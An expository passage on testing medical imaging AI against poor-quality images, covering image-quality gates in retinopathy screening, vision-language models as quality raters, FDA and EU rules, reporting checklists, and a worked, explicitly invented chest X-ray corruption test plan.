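The best-known example of a strict gate is Google's retinopathy software in Thailand. The country had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, and nurses sometimes waited 10 weeks for a specialist to read a photograph. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) had earlier validated the software on 25,326 Thai images, all gradable. Brant and colleagues list its sensitivity in that study as 96.9% for moderate or worse retinopathy.

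For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched nurses use a deep learning system in 11 clinics and interviewed them. They describe a tension between the image quality the system required and what clinics with limited resources could provide. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to the MIT Technology Review article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

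These failures were visible, but they still caused problems for patients and nurses. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses were frustrated when they thought a rejected image showed a healthy eye, and they sometimes spent time retaking or editing it. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that the team later changed the procedure so that specialists would first review the rejected image alongside the patient's records to check whether the patient needed to travel.

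*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) reports on a later, larger study at nine Thai sites. Among 7,651 patients, the software's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked the images. So the software could read eyes well despite the difficulties in the clinics. But the study excluded people whose eyes couldn't be photographed, and 31.5% of the patients needed a referral. The reasons included ungradable images and poor eyesight as well as disease.

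### What happens to rejected patients

Whether an image-quality gate helps depends on how many of the rejected patients come back. In Liberia, about 30% of all referred patients attended the eye clinic, but at least nine of the 11 (82%) whose photographs showed referable retinopathy attended. People may be more willing to travel when told they have a disease than when told their photograph was unclear.

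These rates can be applied to the 100 diseased patients in the opening example, assuming that the specialist examination finds every case:

| Policy for poor images | Patients whose disease a specialist confirms |
|---|---|
| Use the model's output as usual | 69 |
| Reject all 25 and refer the patients | 64 |
| Refer all 25, but tell the 15 with a positive output that the model found signs of disease | 72 |

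Rejecting poor images gives the worst result here, because it discards 15 correct detections and most of the rejected patients never return. It would do better than using the output as usual if at least half of them came back. It also ensures that none of the 25 patients leaves with a false all-clear, a benefit the table doesn't show. The third policy keeps positive results from poor images and treats negative ones as no result. This causes extra false alarms if poor quality makes the model flag healthy patients, as blur did in the scaphoid fracture test.

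### Can vision-language models judge image quality?

A general vision-language model could in principle screen images of every type for quality, without separate training for each. *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (2026) tested 16 vision-language models, five of them medical, by asking each to rate clean and corrupted images from 1 to 5.

The models' average quality ratings for clean images ranged from 1.5 to 4.0, so a quality check that required at least a 3 would reject most clean images with one model and accept most with another. Ratings from three of the models had almost no correlation with those from the rest.

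On average, pixelation lowered the ratings by 20.6% and brightness changes lowered them by 0.8%. The small drop for brightness may be correct if the anatomy is still visible. But some ratings rose when they should have fallen. For example, impulse noise raised one model's ratings of mammograms by 31%, perhaps because the white specks looked like calcium deposits. A gate that made this mistake would rank noisy images above clean ones.

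The researchers also added a sentence to the request while leaving the images clean. Stating that the image came from a world-class institution raised the ratings by 17% on average, and stating that it came from an old device lowered them by 15%. One sentence could therefore matter almost as much as the most harmful corruption. MedGemma-27B reacted most consistently to damaged images, which makes it look like the best candidate for a gate, but mentioning an old device lowered its ratings of clean images by 38%. If it had access to the scanner's details, it might reject good images from a clinic with older equipment.

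The study compares corrupted images with clean ones and has no quality ratings by doctors, so it can't show how often a model would accept an image that a radiologist would reject. A hospital would need to know this before using a model to screen image quality. The evidence so far gives little reason to prefer these models to a small network trained on expert labels.

### When selecting good images is legitimate

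Testing only on clean images is defensible when a product accepts only good images. Every diagnostic test has conditions of use, and the relevant figure is its accuracy under those conditions. Including images that the product would reject would understate its accuracy.

Google's software in India comes close to meeting this condition. Brant and colleagues report a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for severe retinopathy on gradable photographs. The developers made the quality gate strict to give the diagnostic model better images. Staff took up to three photographs of each eye, and if none was gradable, they used drops to widen the pupils and tried again. They referred patients whose images were still ungradable. A test on clean images is much less misleading in such a system, because the clinic enforces the image standard and has a plan for patients whose images don't meet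 it.

Excluding poor images from a test is defensible only if the clinic excludes them by the same standard. In Moga, the human graders excluded 7.3% of eyes and the software only 0.6%. Accuracy measured only on the eyes the graders accepted would leave out 46 eyes that the software still diagnosed. Selection by hand is even harder to reproduce, because a dermatology clinic that uses whatever photograph the nurse took has no researcher to pick the best one.

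In endoscopy, doctors can partly meet the image-quality standard by cleaning and expanding the oesophagus better. But a system that runs on live video will still receive blurred frames whenever the camera moves. Unless a filter removes those frames before the system analyses them, its results on carefully chosen still images don't show how well it works in practice.

Reviewers also need to decide which images to exclude before they see the model's answers, because otherwise they can easily blame a missed cancer on the image. Suppose a model detects 80 of 100 cancers, and a reviewer then looks only at the 20 misses and excludes 10 for poor quality. The sensitivity rises from 80% to 89% (80/90), although some of the 80 detected cancers may have had images that were just as poor.

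## What should a corruption test contain before a medical model is used?

A corruption test should contain the image faults that occur where clinicians will use the model, at strengths that local staff recognise. Before seeing any results, the testers should also set a limit on how much sensitivity the model may lose. Current law and official advice leave almost all of these choices to the developer.

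### What the law requires and what regulators advise

| Text | Status | What it covers | Corruption test or pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device regulations | Binding | Design validation, risk management, reporting of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions | Neither |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Advice, still a draft in July 2026 | Robustness to foreseeable changes in the input | Gives examples of image changes, no pass mark |
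| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Neither |
| Good machine learning practice principles | Advice | Testing under clinically relevant conditions | Neither |

In the United States, developers can't avoid these rules by presenting a model that reads X-rays as decision support. The legal exemption for such software doesn't cover programs that analyse medical images, according to Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*.

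The most detailed advice is in FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). It recommends that developers assess robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data", as far as the risk warrants. An appendix notes that image classifiers may be sensitive to rotation, changes in light intensity and random noise, especially when a phone camera takes the picture. The draft mentions these typical corruptions only as factors that a developer may consider when studying how repeatable the output is.

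The FDA wants developers to set their own success criteria before the study and justify them clinically, rather than meet a general pass mark. It also advises them to process test images only in ways that match real use, and to justify any exclusions by what the finished device will do. A developer who removes blurred X-rays from the test set would therefore need a device that also rejects them.

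The final FDA guidance may take some time, because the agency has put it on its B-list, the lower of two priority levels. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal 2027.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of robustness and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It doesn't give a number for "appropriate", but the European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

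An amendment known as the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, moved the date on which Article 15 starts to apply to medical devices. The law firm CMS gives the new date for AI built into medical devices as 2 August 2028. The framework could change again before then. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains that the Commission proposed in December 2025 to make the EU's medical device rules, which already bind manufacturers, the main framework for such products.

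Regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published the good machine learning practice principles in 2021. Principle 7 concerns the performance of the doctor and the model together. This matters for corrupted images because a radiologist may catch the model's error on a visibly poor X-ray, or may trust the model more when the image is hard to read.

### What researchers have to report

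Reporting guidelines tell researchers what to describe in a paper, and have no legal force of their own. Ochman, Korbaś and colleagues (2026) reviewed 16 guidelines, checklists and evaluation frameworks in *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology*. Twelve cover how researchers prepare the images, and 13 cover external or independent testing. None covers the whole path from development to monitoring after release, and the review's summary of requirements doesn't list degraded images as a separate topic.

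CLAIM, a 44-item checklist for medical imaging studies, is one of the four documents that Ochman and colleagues recommend without changes. It covers steps such as resampling and windowing, which can hide or worsen an image fault. It also covers case exclusion and robustness or sensitivity analysis, but researchers choose which analysis to run.

The review did not cover two broader guidelines because they aren't specific to radiology. STARD-AI, for studies of diagnostic accuracy, covers eligibility and how missing or inconclusive results are handled, so readers should be able to see how many patients were left out because of poor images. FUTURE-AI includes robustness among its six principles and recommends testing under the variations seen in real practice. Of the three, it comes closest to recommending a corruption test.

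A study can follow a checklist carefully and still use a weak test. Ochman and colleagues themselves caution that following a guideline doesn't ensure a model will work elsewhere.

### A test that was too mild to fail

A developer who chooses both the corruptions and their strength can easily design a test that almost any model would pass. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An explainable dual-modal diagnostic model for coronary artery disease*, trained a model to detect narrowed heart arteries from photographs of the tongue and face. They tested it on 200 people from a second hospital site, half of whom had the disease. Then they changed the brightness or contrast of the photographs by up to 20%, or added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02.

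The AUC was 0.896 on the original photographs and between 0.893 and 0.900 on the altered ones. For noise, the results table has 0.830 in every column, even the one for the change in AUC. This must be a misprint, so only the text supports the noise result. The stable AUC did not mask a large loss of sensitivity, since the model detected 86 of the 100 patients on the original images, 86 after the brightness change and 87 after the contrast change. False alarms stayed about the same, at 21, 20 and 22.

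The brightness result has some value because the test included lighting changes larger than the typical difference between the two sites. Both sites used the same camera model, and the median colour difference between them for faces was about 4.5 units on a standard colour scale. Darkening a light grey by 20% moves it by about 13 units on that scale.

The noise test was much weaker. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as is usual, the noise was a quarter as strong as the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. Some of the model's inputs are also average colours over the whole face or tongue, and averaging removes nearly all of this noise. Over 100,000 pixels, the error in the average would be

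$$\frac{0.02}{\sqrt{100{,}000}} \approx 0.00006$$

Any model that relied on average colour would pass such a test, however badly it handled other faults.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model is stable across diverse imaging conditions and suggest using it in community clinics and at home. But their photographs came from a sealed chamber with controlled lighting and a chin rest, and staff retook any that were blurred. Phone photographs taken at home could be blurred, have a colour cast or be taken from an awkward angle, and they didn't test any of these conditions.

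The sample was also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the clean AUC ran from 0.850 to 0.941. Zhao and colleagues point out that the intervals for clean and altered images overlap, but overlapping intervals don't prove that two results are equal. An interval for the paired change in AUC would have shown how large a loss the data could rule out.

The simplest improvement would be to increase each corruption until the model fails. This would show how far ordinary conditions are from those that cause failure, and confirm that the test can detect failure.

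### Choosing faults for a chest X-ray model

Suppose a developer has a triage model that checks chest X-rays for a collapsed lung and moves suspicious ones to the top of the radiologist's reading list. If the model misses a case, the patient waits in the ordinary queue. The model and all the figures for it below are invented.

The testers start with the hospital's records of X-rays that radiographers rejected and repeated. These records list the faults that occur, but the model will never receive most of those images. The testers therefore also review 1,000 consecutive X-rays that staff accepted, and count the faults that remain:

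| Fault | Portable machine | Fixed X-ray room | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain from too few photons | 15% | 4% | Simulated |
| Low contrast from scattered radiation | 20% | 3% | Simulated |
| Blur from movement | 8% | 2% | Simulated |
| Patient turned to one side | 25% | 5% | Real |
| Tubes or wires over the lung | 40% | 6% | Real |

The last two faults need real images because no simple filter can turn a patient's chest or place a tube realistically.

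Radiographers then set the severity levels by viewing each simulated fault at increasing strength. A level 1 image has a visible fault, but they would accept it without hesitation. Level 2 is the worst image they would accept, and level 3 is one they would retake, which the model's quality gate should reject. Radiologists check that the collapsed lung is still visible at levels 1 and 2, so that the labels remain correct.

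### Setting the largest acceptable loss

The developer fixes the model version and the operating threshold before the test and keeps both for every image.

Clinicians decide how much sensitivity the model may lose. Suppose 100 patients a year have a collapsed lung and a grainy X-ray. At a sensitivity of 90%, the model misses 10 of them, and at 85% it misses 15. If the clinicians will accept at most five more delayed diagnoses a year, the limit is a loss of 5 percentage points.

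The entire confidence interval for the loss in sensitivity has to stay below the allowed limit. The FDA similarly advises comparing a confidence limit with the performance goal, because a single estimate doesn't account for chance. Suppose the allowed loss is 5 points and the test has 700 patients with a collapsed lung. After the corruption, the model misses 40 patients it had detected before and detects 12 it had missed. The loss is 28/700, or 4 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 6 points. The model fails because the true loss could exceed 5 points.

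The number of patients needed can be estimated in advance. If d is the share of diseased patients whose result changes in either direction, Δ is the expected loss and δ is the limit, then an 80% chance of passing requires about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(d-\Delta^2)}{(\delta-\Delta)^2}$$

With d = 0.08, Δ = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the test needs about 690 patients with the disease, or about 250 if the corruption causes no real loss (Δ = 0). A developer with only 50 such patients can still look for large failures but can't show that the model meets a 5-point limit.

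A poor model can lose very little performance when images are corrupted, so the plan also sets a minimum sensitivity. It limits the number of false alarms too, since too many would fill the top of the reading list with healthy patients.

### Combining faults

Grain and low contrast tend to occur together in portable X-rays because larger patients scatter more radiation and let fewer photons through. If the two faults were independent, they would occur together in 15% × 20% = 3% of these images. If the review finds both in 9%, the combination is more common than blur and deserves its own test. The testers reduce the contrast before adding the noise, as happens in a real scan.

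Three simulated faults, each at two levels, give six tests of single faults, 12 of pairs and eight of all three together. If a model had to pass all 26, even a good one would probably fail at least one by chance. The testers should choose in advance a few conditions that decide whether the model passes, such as each fault at level 2 and the common pair. They can report the other results without a pass mark.

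### Patient groups and rejected images

An acceptable average can hide a large drop in performance in one group. The FDA recommends reporting results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease type, site and equipment. For this model, the testers should also report results separately for portable X-rays and those taken in a fixed room, and by body size, which is linked to grain and low contrast.

Estimates for small groups are uncertain. With 60 diseased patients and the same 8% share of changed results, the confidence interval for the loss extends about 7 percentage points in each direction. The FDA doesn't expect a group to be large enough for a firm conclusion unless the developer makes a specific claim about it. If a small group shows a large loss, the developer should still collect more cases.

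The report must also count the images that the quality gate rejects. FDA warns that a strict gate may remove difficult cases and make the model look better than it is. It recommends a worst-case calculation in which every rejected image counts as an error. Suppose two versions of the triage model each receive X-rays from 200 patients with a collapsed lung:

| Version | Rejected | Detected | Sensitivity on accepted images | Worst-case sensitivity |
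|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict gate | 30 | 160 | 94% | 80% |
| Lenient gate | 10 | 174 | 92% | 87% |

The strict version no longer looks better once the rejected patients are counted. The worst case is too pessimistic if staff immediately repeat rejected X-rays, so the plan should also record how many repeats succeed.

### Checking the suite against real images

The developer then tests the model at hospitals that supplied no training data. The FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Each site provides consecutive X-rays, including poor-quality ones. Where possible, the label comes from a CT scan or later X-ray instead of the poor-quality image.

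Results on real poor-quality X-rays can show whether the test suite was too mild. Suppose the suite predicts a sensitivity of 86% on such X-rays, but the model detects only 117 of 150 collapsed lungs (78%). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 85%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The suite may omit a fault that occurs in real X-rays, its corruption levels may be too low, or patients with poor X-rays may have smaller collapses that are harder to see. Radiologists can review the 33 misses to find out which explanation fits best.

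### Monitoring after release

A hospital can watch for some problems before it has confirmed diagnoses. Suppose the model normally flags about 30 of 500 X-rays a week, or 6%, and chance variation gives that count a standard deviation of about 5. If it flags only 15 one week, staff should look for a cause. There may have been fewer collapsed lungs, or a new detector setting may have lowered the model's scores. Exposure records and a sample of that week's images can help staff determine which happened.

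Monitoring also needs confirmed cases, because false alarms and misses can both rise while the number of flagged X-rays stays the same. Every few months, radiologists can compare the model's output with final diagnoses, especially for portable X-rays. They add any new fault to the test suite, and the developer reruns the whole suite before each software update.

A developer that plans to retrain the model on such faults can describe the change and the tests in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which is final guidance, explains how. The developer should test the retrained model on new poor-quality images kept out of training and hold it to the original limit on lost sensitivity.
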